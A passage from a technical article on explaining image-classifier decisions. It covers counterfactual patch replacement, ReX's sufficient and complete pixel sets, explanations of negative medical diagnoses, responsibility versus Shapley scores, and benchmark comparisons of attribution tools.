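There are too many combinations to check, so the method makes one replacement at a time. It tries every cell of the second photograph in every position, keeps the replacement that raises the foil's log-probability the most, and repeats until the foil becomes more probable than the original label. For a grid of 7 by 7 cells, the first round takes $49 \times 49 = 2{,}401$ trials. A later replacement can make an earlier one unnecessary, so the result isn't always a label-changing set in the strict sense.

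Goyal and colleagues tried the method on handwritten digits, on Sanskrit characters and on photographs of 200 bird species:

| Pictures | Cells in the grid | Network's accuracy | Average replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16 | 98.4% | 2.67 |
| Sanskrit characters | 16 | 66.8% | 1.46 |
| Birds, random foil | 49 | 79.4% | 7.4 |
| Birds, similar-looking foil | 49 | 79.4% | 5.3 |

They also measured how much the explanation depends on the foil. The method chose the same cell of the original as the best one to replace 78% of the time across different photographs of the same foil species, but only 42% of the time across different foil species. The choice of foil species therefore affects which part of the bird the explanation highlights much more than the choice of photograph does.

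The replacements are harder to interpret than the beak example suggests. The selected regions were on the bird 97% of the time, but the two regions in a pair showed the same body part only 20% of the time. In one case, the method replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. The paper's composite pictures, which have the new region pasted in, are only illustrations. The network never had to classify them, and it might not return the foil if it did.

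Later researchers tried to make the regions correspond. *SCOUT* (2020) criticises the earlier method for sometimes highlighting the background, and gives an example in which its own method picks out the throat and bill, which are white and yellow in a Laysan albatross but both black in a sooty albatross. *Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) allows a replacement only if both regions show the same part, and reports explanations that are 27% more semantically consistent than a competing method's. This makes the result easier to read, but if a network separates two species by the background, an explanation that can only exchange matching body parts can't reveal it.

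Goyal and colleagues also tested whether their explanations help people learn. In each session, a machine-learning graduate student used nine training pictures to learn to tell two species apart, then classified five more from memory. After a mistake in training, some students saw the regions that distinguish the two species, some saw a saliency map from Grad-CAM, a tool that uses the network's internal layers, and some were told only that they were wrong. These groups averaged 78.8%, 74.3% and 71.1% on the test, respectively. With 26 students, the confidence level was only 87% for the advantage over no explanation and 51% for the advantage over Grad-CAM. The experiment is weak evidence that explanations help, and almost no evidence that naming a foil makes them more helpful.

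Unlike masking, replacing part of an image can show which missing feature would change the label. For example, a network mistook a red-winged blackbird for a bronzed cowbird, probably because the red spot on the bird's wing was hard to see. When Goyal and colleagues asked why the label was not "red-winged blackbird", their method copied in a red spot from another photograph.

### Sets that are both sufficient and label-changing

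Kelly and Chockler combine the two tests. They call a set of pixels complete if the label stays the same when everything else is masked, the label changes when only the set is masked, and no smaller set within it passes both tests. In the cat picture, the tail passes only the first test, and so do the ears with the eyes. The ears with the tail pass both (rows 10 and 7), as do the eyes with the tail (rows 8 and 9), so here the complete sets are the same as the label-changing ones. They differ in the photograph with three pairs of features, where a complete set consists of one whole pair and one part from each of the other two, four parts in all.

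It is debatable whether an explanation should have to pass both tests. Chockler and Halpern describe an election in which one vote is enough to win and three people, A, B and C, can each vote for the candidate or abstain. Suppose all three vote for her. Each vote is sufficient for her to win, but all three would have to change for her to lose. Under an earlier definition by Mothilal and colleagues, only the three votes together count as an explanation. Chockler and Halpern find this counterintuitive, because A's vote alone seems to explain the result. The same objection applies to complete sets, which here also consist of all three votes. Kelly and Chockler can reply that they want to divide a picture into parts that play different roles for the classifier, and that they don't claim their sets are easier for people to interpret.

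To find a complete set, ReX first ranks the pixels by their share in causing the label. The procedure then builds two pictures at once, adding pixels to a blank picture in ranked order and masking the same pixels in the original. It stops when the first picture gets the original label with enough confidence and the second no longer gets it. It doesn't check whether a smaller set would do, so the result is an approximation.

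Kelly and Chockler call the label of the second picture the inverse classification, and it is often close to the original label. When they masked the complete set for the ladybug, ResNet50 returned "leaf beetle", and for the washbasin it returned "toilet seat". For a photograph labelled "colobus", a kind of monkey, the complete set included the muzzle, and masking the set changed the label to "guenon", another monkey. They conclude that the network relies on the muzzle to tell which monkey it is. This resembles an explanation with a foil, except that the foil comes from the classifier. The inverse classification can also be baffling, as when a different network, MobileNet, mislabelled one picture "ox" and returned "moped" once the complete set was masked.

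The classifier's confidence on a complete set can still differ from its confidence on the original picture. Kelly and Chockler therefore add what they call adjustment pixels until the confidence matches. In the washbasin photograph, these pixels lowered the confidence. In the "ox" picture, the classifier labeled the adjustment pixels alone "picket fence".

They ran the procedure on three networks (ResNet50, MobileNet and Swin_t) and three datasets, including about 4,000 ImageNet photographs. They also replaced ReX's ranking of the pixels with rankings from LIME and Grad-CAM. These are the average sizes as a share of the picture:

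| Ranking | Sufficient set | Complete set plus adjustment pixels |
|---|---|---|
| ReX | 4% | 53% |
| LIME | 14% | 54% |
| Grad-CAM | 5% (ResNet50) to 61% (Swin_t) | 59% |

The difference between 4% and 53% suggests that a small part of a picture determines the label, while much of the rest affects the confidence. The 53% figure may be too high. The procedure adds pixels in a fixed order and stops only when two numbers are almost equal, so it can pass the right confidence and keep adding pixels. That might also be why three quite different rankings produce sets of nearly the same size.

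The boundary between the complete set and the adjustment pixels also depends partly on settings. When Kelly and Chockler required only half of the original confidence, the complete sets shrank and the sets of adjustment pixels grew.

### Explaining why the classifier found nothing

Some classifiers return a label that means something is absent, such as "no tumour". Masking is a poor way to explain such a label, because hiding part of a healthy brain doesn't produce a tumour. In *Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2023), two saliency-map methods highlighted the corners and border of the image for scans in which the network had found no nodule. The researchers took this to mean that the network wasn't concentrating on any part of the interior. A doctor could hardly cite the border as evidence that a thyroid is healthy, and the same pattern appeared when the network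 had missed a nodule.

The rule about shared features explains why we can't point to one region as the reason for a "no tumour" label. To change the label to "tumour", we have to add a tumour, which could go almost anywhere in the brain. Every place with enough room for a tumour is a possible label-changing set. A set of pixels that guarantees "no tumour" whatever the rest of the scan contains must share a pixel with every such place, so it has to be spread over the whole brain.

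Chockler and Halpern propose a "net" of pixels based on this idea. Suppose that a scan has 224 by 224 pixels and that the smallest tumour fills a 20 by 20 square. If we take every 20th pixel in both directions, we get $11 \times 11 = 121$ pixels, or 0.24% of the scan, and any 20 by 20 square contains at least one of them. If all 121 are too dark to be part of a tumour, the scan can't contain one.

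Rarity causes a separate problem. Chockler and Halpern note that fewer than 1% of people develop a brain tumour in their lifetime, and that far fewer have one at any given moment. Take a healthy scan and a single dark pixel in it. They show that this pixel counts as a good explanation of "no tumour" by both of their measures:

- The sufficiency measure $\beta$ is high because nearly all scans get the label "no tumour" anyway.
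- The necessity measure $\alpha$ is high because in most healthy scans we could draw a tumour that includes this pixel, which makes the pixel part of a cause of the label.

Yet one dark pixel is plainly no reason to believe that a brain is healthy.

Chockler and Halpern's solution has two parts. They count only scans of patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour, and they require both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to be very close to 1. Some made-up numbers show how this works. Suppose that tumours occur at ten equally likely sites, never at two at once, and that making one pixel dark at a site is enough to stop the classifier from finding a tumour there. If 0.1% of all scans and 30% of the suspected patients' scans get the label "tumour", then $\beta$ is as follows:

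| Sites with a dark pixel | All scans | Suspected patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.90% | 70% |
| 1 | 99.91% | 73% |
| 5 | 99.95% | 85% |
| 9 | 99.99% | 97% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

If we require a $\beta$ of at least 95%, a single pixel is easily enough among all scans, but among suspected patients we need pixels from nine of the ten sites. As Chockler and Halpern say, the explanation then includes pixels from all the most likely tumour sites.

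The table also shows a limit to their suggestion of making $\beta$ smaller so that the explanation focuses on the most suspicious regions. This works only while $\beta$ stays above the share of scans that get the label "no tumour" anyway. Among the suspected patients, the single pixel would qualify again if $\beta$ were 70%. For the same reason, changing the population is not strictly necessary. With $\beta$ at 99.99%, the explanation would also need nine sites among all scans, though few people would think of setting it that high.

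### Does this require knowledge that the classifier lacks?

Chockler and Halpern's solution uses facts from medicine that a classifier trained only on labelled scans may not reflect. Whether this matters depends on how we use the facts. If we use doctors' suspicions about patients to choose which scans to test, $\beta$ still describes what the classifier does, because we still run it on those scans. Every why-question needs a range of alternatives, and a doctor's list of patients is a reasonable source for one. The same goes for leaving only the suspicious regions of a scan visible.

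Using medical facts in place of a test is riskier. Suppose we space the net according to the smallest tumour known to medicine, but the classifier also returns "tumour" for bright specks half that size. A speck could then fit between the net's pixels, so the net wouldn't guarantee the label. It would explain why the patient has no tumour rather than why the classifier returned "no tumour". Chockler and Halpern seem to have noticed this. An earlier version of their paper refers to the minimal size of tumours, while the published version refers at one point to the smallest tumour that the model recognises. Anyone with access to the classifier could estimate that size by pasting tumours of different sizes into healthy scans.

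The published version also replaces the single pixels with small dark grey patches, because tumours look light on these scans. But whether one dark patch is enough to rule out a tumour again depends on the classifier, and the patch might well have no effect on its output. Chockler and Halpern accept that the approach would not explain why there is no cat in a picture, since pictures of cats contain many colours.

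In the earlier version, Chockler and Halpern instead suggest that to explain why a seascape contains no cat, we can use our knowledge of zoology to leave out the sea, because cats are not marine animals. But the classifier's output may not reflect this fact. Inception-V3 still returned "beagle" for a dog underwater, and a classifier like that could return "cat" for something in the waves. An explanation that leaves out the sea would then be incomplete.

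*Explaining Negative Classifications of AI Models in Tumor Diagnosis* (Kelly, Chockler and Blake, 2025) puts the idea into practice with a tool called nito, tried on several medical datasets. The tool computes a template in advance from the classifier and a dataset, then projects it onto each new scan. This answers part of the objection, because the template comes from the classifier's behaviour and not only from textbooks. But the regions to point at are chosen before anyone has seen the patient's scan, whereas a radiologist would pick the regions that look suspicious in that particular brain.

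### Changing a healthy scan until the label is "tumour"

Another way to explain "no tumour" is to show what would have made the classifier return "tumour". Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues argue in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) that this suits negative results better than masking does. Most earlier methods use an image generator to turn a healthy scan into a diseased one. Kelly and colleagues object that this explains one black box with another. If the generator changes the shape of the skull, for example, we can't tell whether the classifier responds to the skull or the generator just tends to draw it that way.

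Their own method uses no generator. Given a scan that the classifier labels healthy, it takes these steps:

1. Find the most similar scan that the classifier labels diseased.
2. Look up the pixels that explain that scan's label, which ReX has computed in advance, and make a sorted list of their values.
3. Place a small rectangle on the healthy scan, by default at the centre of the other scan's explanation.
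4. Shift each pixel in the rectangle one step towards the nearest value on the list, and run the classifier.
5. Repeat the shift until the label changes or the scan has become too different from the original. In the second case, try a larger rectangle.

A final step smooths the edges of the rectangle. A doctor can also choose the location to test whether changing one particular structure would be enough to change the label.

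Kelly and colleagues tested the method on two existing classifiers, one for brain tumours and one for malignant skin lesions. They used every test image with a negative label, which came to 560 brain scans and 277 skin images. These included images where the classifier had missed something, since a doctor wouldn't yet know which those were. They counted an attempt as a success if the label changed and the new image stayed within a certain distance of the original.

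The method worked best with the values from complete sets. On the brain scans it succeeded 85% of the time within a distance of 0.25 on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look to people. On the skin images it succeeded 67% of the time, but within a larger distance of 0.48. At short distances it did better than two image generators and than pasting in the other image's explanation. At longer distances on the skin images, both generators and pasting succeeded more often, but they changed much of the picture, and pasting sometimes replaced the entire lesion.

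One of the generators also produced images that were far more alike than the originals. Kelly and colleagues think it learned a shortcut, turning every image into nearly the same diseased one. Such an image changes the label but contains little information about the patient's scan.

The comparison somewhat favours the new method, which is designed to minimise distance and stops as soon as the label changes, while the generators are designed to produce realistic-looking images. But closeness also makes a change useful as an explanation, since a completely different image would change the label too.

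The sorted list contains the brightness values from the diseased scan but not their arrangement, so the method doesn't transfer the shape of a tumour. The altered scan may show just a faint smudge that no radiologist would call a tumour. Kelly and colleagues accept this because they want to audit the classifier, and if a smudge is enough to change the diagnosis, the classifier's developers need to know. The smudge is less helpful to a doctor who wants to know why this patient's scan got the label "no tumour", because its default position comes from another patient and doesn't mark where this scan came closest to the label "tumour". Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful.

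## Measuring how much each feature matters

A real photograph has too many combinations of pixels to search exactly for a minimal sufficient set, but ranking the pixels makes an approximate search possible. Restoring pixels to a blank picture in ranked order until the classifier gives the original label again takes at most one run of the classifier per pixel. If the ranking is good, the restored pixels will be close to a minimal sufficient set. A ranking also contains more detail than a set, which only separates the pixels inside it from those outside.

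To rank the features, we need a score for each, and researchers have defined several. For the cat on the lawn, we can calculate three of these scores exactly from the table of 16 maskings.

### Three scores for the same four patches

Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021), in *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*, use a measure called responsibility, which Chockler and Halpern introduced in 2004. It extends the but-for test. A feature may fail that test only because other features keep the label in place, so we may mask some of those first. The features we mask first are called a contingency. Masking the contingency, or any part of it, must leave the label as it was, and masking the feature as well must change it. If the smallest contingency for a feature contains $k$ other features, the feature's responsibility is

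$$\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

A feature that passes the but-for test needs no contingency, so $k = 0$ and its responsibility is 1. If no contingency would make the feature pass the test, its responsibility is 0.

If we mask the ears, the label is still "cat" (row 2), but if we then mask the tail too, the label changes (row 7). The tail's contingency contains one patch, the ears, so its responsibility is 1/2. The ears also get 1/2, because we can mask the tail first (row 4) and then the ears (row 7). The eyes get 1/2 in the same way (rows 4 and 9). The grass gets 0 because no contingency makes the label depend on it. A feature and its smallest contingency together always form a label-changing set, so responsibility by contingency is 1 divided by the size of the smallest label-changing set that contains the feature.

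In 2026, Chockler and colleagues used sufficient sets instead. They define a feature's sufficient responsibility as 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal sufficient set that contains it, or 0 if there is no such set. The tail is sufficient alone, so it gets 1. The ears and eyes are sufficient only together, so each gets 1/2, and the grass again gets 0. Chockler and colleagues prove that this is the older measure applied to the blank picture, if the blank picture has a different label. We count how many features we would have to restore to bring the label back, rather than how many we would have to mask to remove it.

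The third score, the Shapley value, comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. Suppose that we reveal the patches one at a time in a random order and give the credit for "cat" to the patch whose arrival produces the label. A patch's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. In general,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

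where $N$ is the set of all $n$ features and $v(S)$ is the outcome when only the features in $S$ are visible. Here $v(S)$ is 1 for "cat" and 0 for "not cat", though for a real classifier it is usually the score of the class. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$.

Adding the grass never changes the label, so we can ignore it and consider the six orders in which we can add the other three patches. In four of them, adding the tail changes the label to "cat". In the other two, the tail comes last, and the label changes to "cat" when we add the second patch, which is the ears in one order and the eyes in the other. The Shapley values are therefore 4/6 for the tail and 1/6 each for the ears and eyes.

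| Score | Ears (A) | Eyes (B) | Tail (C) | Grass (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility by contingency | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Sufficient responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0 |

All three scores separate the grass from the other patches, but they differ on the tail because they measure different things. Responsibility by contingency measures how much else we would have to mask before the label depended on the feature. Sufficient responsibility measures how few features can keep the label when this one is included and the label would be lost without it. The Shapley value is the feature's average contribution, and the values for all features add up to the difference between the outcomes for the full picture and the blank one.

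In the election where one vote is enough and three people vote for the candidate, each voter has a responsibility by contingency of 1/3, because the other two votes would have to change before that voter's could affect the result. Each voter's Shapley value is also 1/3. Each has a sufficient responsibility of 1, because any one of the votes would have elected the candidate. Sufficient responsibility is therefore the right measure of who could have elected her alone, but a poor way to share out the credit, because the three scores add up to 3.

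The scores can also rank two features in opposite orders. Suppose a different classifier returns "cat" if the ears and eyes are both visible, or if the nose is visible together with at least two of four whisker patches. The ears have a sufficient responsibility of 1/2 and the nose only 1/3, because the nose needs two whisker patches. But any two of the four will do, so adding the nose completes a sufficient set more often than adding the ears does. The nose's Shapley value is about 0.30, compared with 0.20 for the ears. Their contingency-based responsibilities are both 1/2. A Shapley value can also be negative, for a feature that mostly counts against the label, while neither kind of responsibility can.

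We can't tell from any of the scores which features belong together. In the earlier photograph with three pairs of features, any one pair is enough for "cat". By symmetry, all six features must have equal scores under any of the three definitions. If we break the ties at random and restore features until the label returns, the second feature completes a pair only one time in five. Otherwise, we restore at least one feature that we didn't need.

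### How ReX ranks the pixels

Exact scores are no easier to compute than exact sets. To find a pixel's sufficient responsibility, we could search for the size of the smallest sufficient set that contains it by repeatedly halving the range of possible sizes. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, this takes only about 16 questions, but each one asks whether a set of a certain size exists, and nobody knows how to answer that efficiently. ReX therefore scores large pieces of the picture first and looks more closely only at the promising ones:

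1. Divide the picture at random into four rectangles, which serve as superpixels.
2. Run the classifier on every combination of visible rectangles. There are 15 with at least one rectangle visible, and one of these is the full picture, whose label we already know.
3. Use the resulting labels to compute the responsibility of each rectangle.
4. Choose a combination that keeps the label and divide each of its rectangles into four in turn, scoring the new pieces in the same way. While one rectangle is being divided, leave the others in the combination visible, because the label may depend on them.
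5. Stop when the pieces contain fewer than 10 pixels or when all four pieces have the same responsibility. Share each piece's responsibility equally among its pixels.
6. Repeat all this with new random divisions, 20 by default, and average the scores of each pixel.
7. Starting from a blank picture, restore the pixels in order of their scores until the classifier returns the original label.

If the first four rectangles happened to match the four patches of the cat picture, ReX would find that the tail alone keeps the label, and that the ears and eyes together do too. By default, it then examines further only the combination with the smallest area. If the patches are equal in size, this is the tail, so ReX would not examine the ears and eyes further until another random division favored them, for example by cutting the tail in two.

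Chockler and colleagues prove that the number of classifier runs grows at most in proportion to $2^s n N$, where $s$ is the number of rectangles per division, $n$ the number of pixels and $N$ the number of starting divisions. This is why ReX uses only four rectangles at a time, since eight would need 255 combinations instead of 15. They argue that using four loses nothing, because dividing the pieces again produces a finer division. The actual number of runs is much smaller than the bound. If every cut produced equal quarters and ReX followed one rectangle at each stage, seven rounds would reduce the pieces of a 224 by 224 picture to fewer than 10 pixels. With 15 runs per round and 20 starting divisions, this would take about 2,100 runs, roughly twice the 1,000 maskings that LIME uses by default.

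The final scores differ noticeably from sufficient responsibility as defined. If the smallest sufficient set that contains a pixel has 1,500 pixels, the pixel's exact score is 1/1,500. ReX gives the pixel an equal share of its rectangle's score, which favours small rectangles. Each pixel in a 100-pixel rectangle with a responsibility of 1/2 gets 0.005, while each pixel in a 1,000-pixel rectangle with a responsibility of 1 gets only 0.001. This may well be a sensible way to favour precisely located pieces, but the scores are useful mainly for ranking pixels.

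### A mismatch between the definition and the algorithm

The 2026 paper is also inconsistent about the responsibility of a rectangle. It defines sufficient responsibility by the number of features that stay *visible*, but its algorithm finds the smallest number $k$ of *masked* rectangles in any masked picture that keeps the label and leaves the given rectangle visible, then returns $1/(k+1)$. Chockler and colleagues printed the same algorithm in 2021, when their definition of responsibility did count masked features.

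The algorithm as written would give even the grass a positive score, because masking only the ears leaves the grass visible and the label unchanged. The accompanying text adds the condition that masking the rectangle as well must change the label. With this condition, the algorithm gives the ears, eyes, tail and grass scores of 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which are their responsibilities by contingency. Under the definition of sufficient responsibility, the scores should be 1/2, 1/2, 1 and 0.

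An example in the same paper matches the definition but not the algorithm. The classifier needs both rectangles on the left side of a picture, and the paper gives each a responsibility of 0.5. But masking either one alone in the full picture changes the label, so $k = 0$ and the algorithm would give each a responsibility of 1. The simplest correction is to let $k$ be the number of *other visible* rectangles, which gives the right values in both examples.

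The choice of count can affect which pixels ReX restores first. If the tail ranks above the ears and eyes, ReX restores only the tail, which is a minimal sufficient set. If the three patches tie, they can come in any of six orders. In two of these, the tail comes second, so ReX also restores the ears or the eyes, which the label doesn't need. Averaging over many random divisions will break most ties in a real picture, but not necessarily in favour of the smallest set.

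The error undermines the claim that ReX computes each rectangle's sufficient responsibility exactly, unless the program differs from the printed algorithm. The documentation of rex_xai, the package that contains ReX, lists a function for responsibility but gives no formula, so it doesn't show which count the program uses. The error doesn't undermine the claim that ReX's final set keeps the label, because ReX checks this with the classifier. The measured results also stand, since they come from running the program.

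### Insertion and deletion scores

Researchers often compare rankings from different tools using two scores that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced in 2018. For the insertion score, we start from a blank picture, restore the pixels in ranked order and plot the classifier's confidence in the original label. The score is the area under the curve, and a high score means the confidence rises early. For the deletion score, we start from the full picture and mask the pixels in the same order. A low score is supposed to be better, because it means the confidence falls early.

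If the toy classifier's confidence in "cat" is either 1 or 0, and we join the points with straight lines, a few possible rankings of the four patches get these scores:

| Ranking | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| tail, ears, eyes, grass | 0.875 | 0.375 |
| ears, tail, eyes, grass | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| ears, eyes, tail, grass | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| grass, ears, eyes, tail | 0.375 | 0.875 |

A ranking gets a good insertion score if it begins with a small sufficient set, and a good deletion score if it begins with a small set that changes the label when masked. The third ranking begins with a minimal sufficient set but has a poor deletion score, because the label stays the same until we mask the tail of the ranking. Chockler and colleagues reject deletion as a measure of quality because a correct ranking can score poorly when several parts of the picture are each sufficient.

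Both scores also depend on the replacement value. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports results for its ranking method on the network ConvNeXt Small with different replacements. Switching from black to blurred content raised the insertion score from 0.57 to 0.63, which looks like an improvement, but also raised the deletion score from 0.12 to 0.18, which looks like a worse result. We can therefore compare scores from two papers only if both used the same replacement.

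### Comparing ReX with eight other tools

Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with eight other tools on three networks: ResNet50, ConvNext-Large and the vision transformer ViT-B/32. The four datasets were a small version of ImageNet, two sets of photographs in which people had outlined the objects (VOC2012 and ECSSD), and the team's own "Photobombing" pictures. They ran every tool with its default settings.

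Three of the tools need only the classifier's output:

- LIME fits a weighted regression to the results of random maskings, as described earlier.
- RISE also masks the picture at random, and scores a pixel by the classifier's average confidence when that pixel is visible.
- KernelShap uses LIME's approach to estimate Shapley values.

The other five methods use gradients or the network's internal layers. Grad-CAM traces the gradient of the class score back to the last convolutional layer and produces a coarse map in a single backward pass. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank picture to the original. GradientShap uses a similar calculation to estimate Shapley values, and NoiseTunnel smooths the output of Integrated Gradients by adding random noise to the picture. LRP passes the output back through all the layers and divides it among the pixels, but Chockler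 and colleagues could run it only on ResNet50.

None of these tools produces a minimal sufficient set, so Chockler and colleagues took each tool's ranking and applied ReX's last step to it, restoring pixels until the label returned. These are the results for ImageNet, with the average size of the set as a percentage of the picture:

| Tool | Size, ResNet50 | Size, ConvNext | Size, ViT | Insertion, ResNet50 | Deletion, ResNet50 |
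|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 2.9% | 16.9% | 1.11 | 0.34 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 3.4% | 62.8% | 1.01 | 0.41 |
| LIME | 6.5% | 4.9% | 22.5% | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| RISE | 10.3% | 6.2% | 33.6% | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| NoiseTunnel | 18.5% | 11.2% | 39.0% | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| LRP | 27.5% | – | – | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| GradientShap | 28.6% | 13.9% | 38.7% | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Integrated Gradients | 40.6% | 34.1% | 47.1% | 0.53 | 0.18 |
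| KernelShap | 66.9% | 43.6% | 54.8% | 0.25 | 0.26 |

(An insertion score can be above 1 because Chockler and colleagues divide by the confidence in the full picture.)

ReX had the smallest average sets for all twelve combinations of network and dataset. Its explanations averaged between 3% and 5% of the picture for ResNet50 and ConvNext, but for the vision transformer the averages ranged from 14% on the Photobombing pictures to 22% on VOC2012. Chockler and colleagues report the 3% to 5% range without limiting it to the first two networks, though they mention that all the tools produced larger explanations for the vision transformer.

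ReX's lead is also smaller on some measures than the paper's summary suggests. ReX had the highest insertion score in only seven of the twelve combinations, although the paper says it outperforms the other tools on insertion. LIME was better in the other five, including all four datasets for the vision transformer. GradientShap had the lowest deletion score in eleven combinations and NoiseTunnel in one. GradientShap's ranking for ResNet50 scores very well on deletion, yet we have to restore more than a quarter of the picture before the label returns. Perhaps its high-ranking pixels are scattered across the object, so masking them disrupts the whole object while restoring them shows too little of any part.

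ReX tries to minimise the size of the sufficient set. As it builds its ranking, it repeatedly tests whether small pieces of the picture are enough for the label when the rest is masked. Grad-CAM and GradientShap were not designed to pass that test, so their larger sets don't show that they are wrong about what they measure. The insertion score is not an independent check either, since it also depends on how soon the label's confidence rises on a blank background. The results are still good evidence for using ReX to find a small sufficient set on a blank background.

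For convolutional networks, Grad-CAM does almost as well as ReX and is faster. It computes its map almost instantly, while ReX and LIME need about 4 seconds and RISE about 10. Extraction then takes longer for Grad-CAM, because a worse ranking means more pixels have to be restored, so the totals are about 4 seconds for Grad-CAM and 6 for ReX. Grad-CAM is also less consistent. On ImageNet with ResNet50, the sizes of its sets had a standard deviation of 8.4% of the picture, compared with 3.5% for ReX. On the vision transformer it was the worst tool, possibly because transformers don't have the stack of convolutional layers that Grad-CAM was designed for.

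The Photobombing pictures allow a test that doesn't depend on size. Chockler and colleagues placed the added patches so that they didn't change the label, so a good explanation should avoid them. With ResNet50, 97% of the area of ReX's sets was outside the patches, compared with 85% to 92% for the other tools. KernelShap scored the 92%, but its sets covered two thirds of the picture. Sets that large would contain many irrelevant pixels anyway, so a random choice of pixels might also score about 92%. If so, Grad-CAM's 85% is worse than chance.

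This result is harder to interpret because the paper describes the patches as randomly coloured in one place and as black in another. If both the patches and the replacement value were black, masking a patch would not change the picture, and a tool that works by masking could hardly give the patch any credit. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection in radar images, describes the same problem. A region whose values match the replacement value can get a low score even when it is important, as might happen with a black cat's fur.

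### Testing the scores against an exact answer

For photographs, nobody knows the exact scores, so a test can only compare one approximation with another. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly, 2025) avoids this problem by applying explanation methods to logical formulas instead of pictures. The rule for the cat on the lawn, "(A and B) or C", is such a formula.

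If each variable occurs only once in a formula, they can compute responsibility by contingency in two quick passes. The first pass works outwards from the variables and counts how many of them would have to change to flip each part of the formula. "A and B" flips if either patch disappears, so it needs one change, and C also needs one. The whole formula flips only if both parts flip, so it needs two. The second pass works back towards the variables. To make the label depend on C, we first have to flip "A and B", which takes one change, and to make it depend on A or B, we first have to flip C, which also takes one. Each of the three patches therefore has $k = 1$ and a responsibility of 1/2, as we found from the table of maskings. For other formulas, they check every combination of values.

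Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues generated ten random formulas of each size from 3 to 10 variables and trained a neural network on each one until it made no mistakes. They then compared the output of several tools with the exact responsibilities. For this they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two sets of scores divide the credit in the same proportions. One of the tools was B-ReX, their adaptation of ReX to such formulas. These are the average divergences for formulas with 10 variables:

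| Tool | Formulas with only "and" and "or" | Formulas that also use "not" and "exclusive or" |
|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| DeepLift | 0.072 | 0.109 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.075 | 0.105 |
| Plain gradients | 0.146 | 0.122 |
| Shapley values | 0.175 | 0.269 |
| KernelShap | 0.206 | 0.303 |
| Input times gradient | 0.487 | 0.342 |

(DeepLift compares the activity inside the network with its activity for a reference input.)

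B-ReX came closest to the exact answer in both columns, but the comparison favours it. The exact answer is responsibility by contingency, which B-ReX was built to approximate, while tools for Shapley values estimate a different quantity. In the cat picture, even the exact Shapley values of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 have a divergence of about 0.06 from the three equal responsibilities, or 0.08 with base-2 logarithms. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues attribute the poor results mainly to sampling and to the assumption that the variables' contributions add up, but some of the divergence must come from this difference in definition.

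The experiment is more informative about KernelShap, because it also includes a second tool that estimates Shapley values. On three-variable formulas of one fixed form, using only "and" and "or", the second tool picked exactly the right top features 70% of the time and KernelShap only 5%. Both tools estimate the same quantity, so KernelShap's estimates must be very poor with its default settings. That casts doubt on Chockler and colleagues' suggestion, based on the comparison on photographs, that explaining images is not a natural fit for KernelShap. KernelShap ran with default settings there too, so the fact that its sets contained two thirds of the picture may be weak evidence of how well exact Shapley values would do.

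### How much do the rankings disagree?

Practitioners who run several tools on the same prediction often get conflicting answers. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that the median rank correlations were below 0.5 between methods commonly treated as interchangeable. (A rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.) *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) reports that, in the same study, LIME, KernelShap and Integrated Gradients frequently gave contradictory results.

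We should expect much of this disagreement because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues, plain gradients and KernelShap compute different quantities. Disagreement is informative only when two methods use the same definition of the outcome, the same replacement value and the same kinds of changes to the input. The four patches support this argument, since the three scores disagree about the tail even though we computed each one correctly.

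*Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) found the same pattern among gradient methods in networks that predict behaviour from brain scans. Scores from Integrated Gradients had a correlation of at least 0.96 with scores from multiplying each input by its gradient. Both methods take the size of the input into account. Plain gradients, which do not, had correlations with these two methods that were close to zero or slightly negative, reaching −0.35 in one case. As the paper notes, the high correlation shows only that two related methods are consistent, since two methods with the same fault would also agree.

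Disagreement within a single method is harder to excuse. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* points out that the scores from one masking method can change with its settings, including the value that replaces masked pixels. A user who wants to know which part of a picture mattered may not care, or even know, whether the tool replaced pixels with black or grey. If each setting defines a slightly different question, somebody has to decide which one the user was asking.

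Rankings for the same picture also differ from one network to another. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) examined networks that predict people's judgements of whether an image looks authentic. Grad-CAM's maps were much more consistent within one network design than between designs. Correlations between designs were low to moderate on average and varied widely from picture to picture. This need not be a fault in Grad-CAM, because two networks can reach the same answer from different parts of a picture. Random noise is an unlikely explanation, because the maps were consistent within each design.

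A ranking should also change when we ask about a different label. *CASE* (2025) tested this by comparing the top 5% of pixels for a network's most likely label with those for its second most likely label. Grad-CAM often failed to distinguish the two, especially on ResNet and VGG, another convolutional network. Such a map may correctly show where the animal is, but it doesn't explain why the label is one bird rather than another. Insertion and deletion scores would not reveal this problem, because they track the confidence in a single label. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) criticizes existing evaluation measures in general for testing almost exclusively how the highlighted pixels affect the score of one class.

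## Images with several sufficient causes at once

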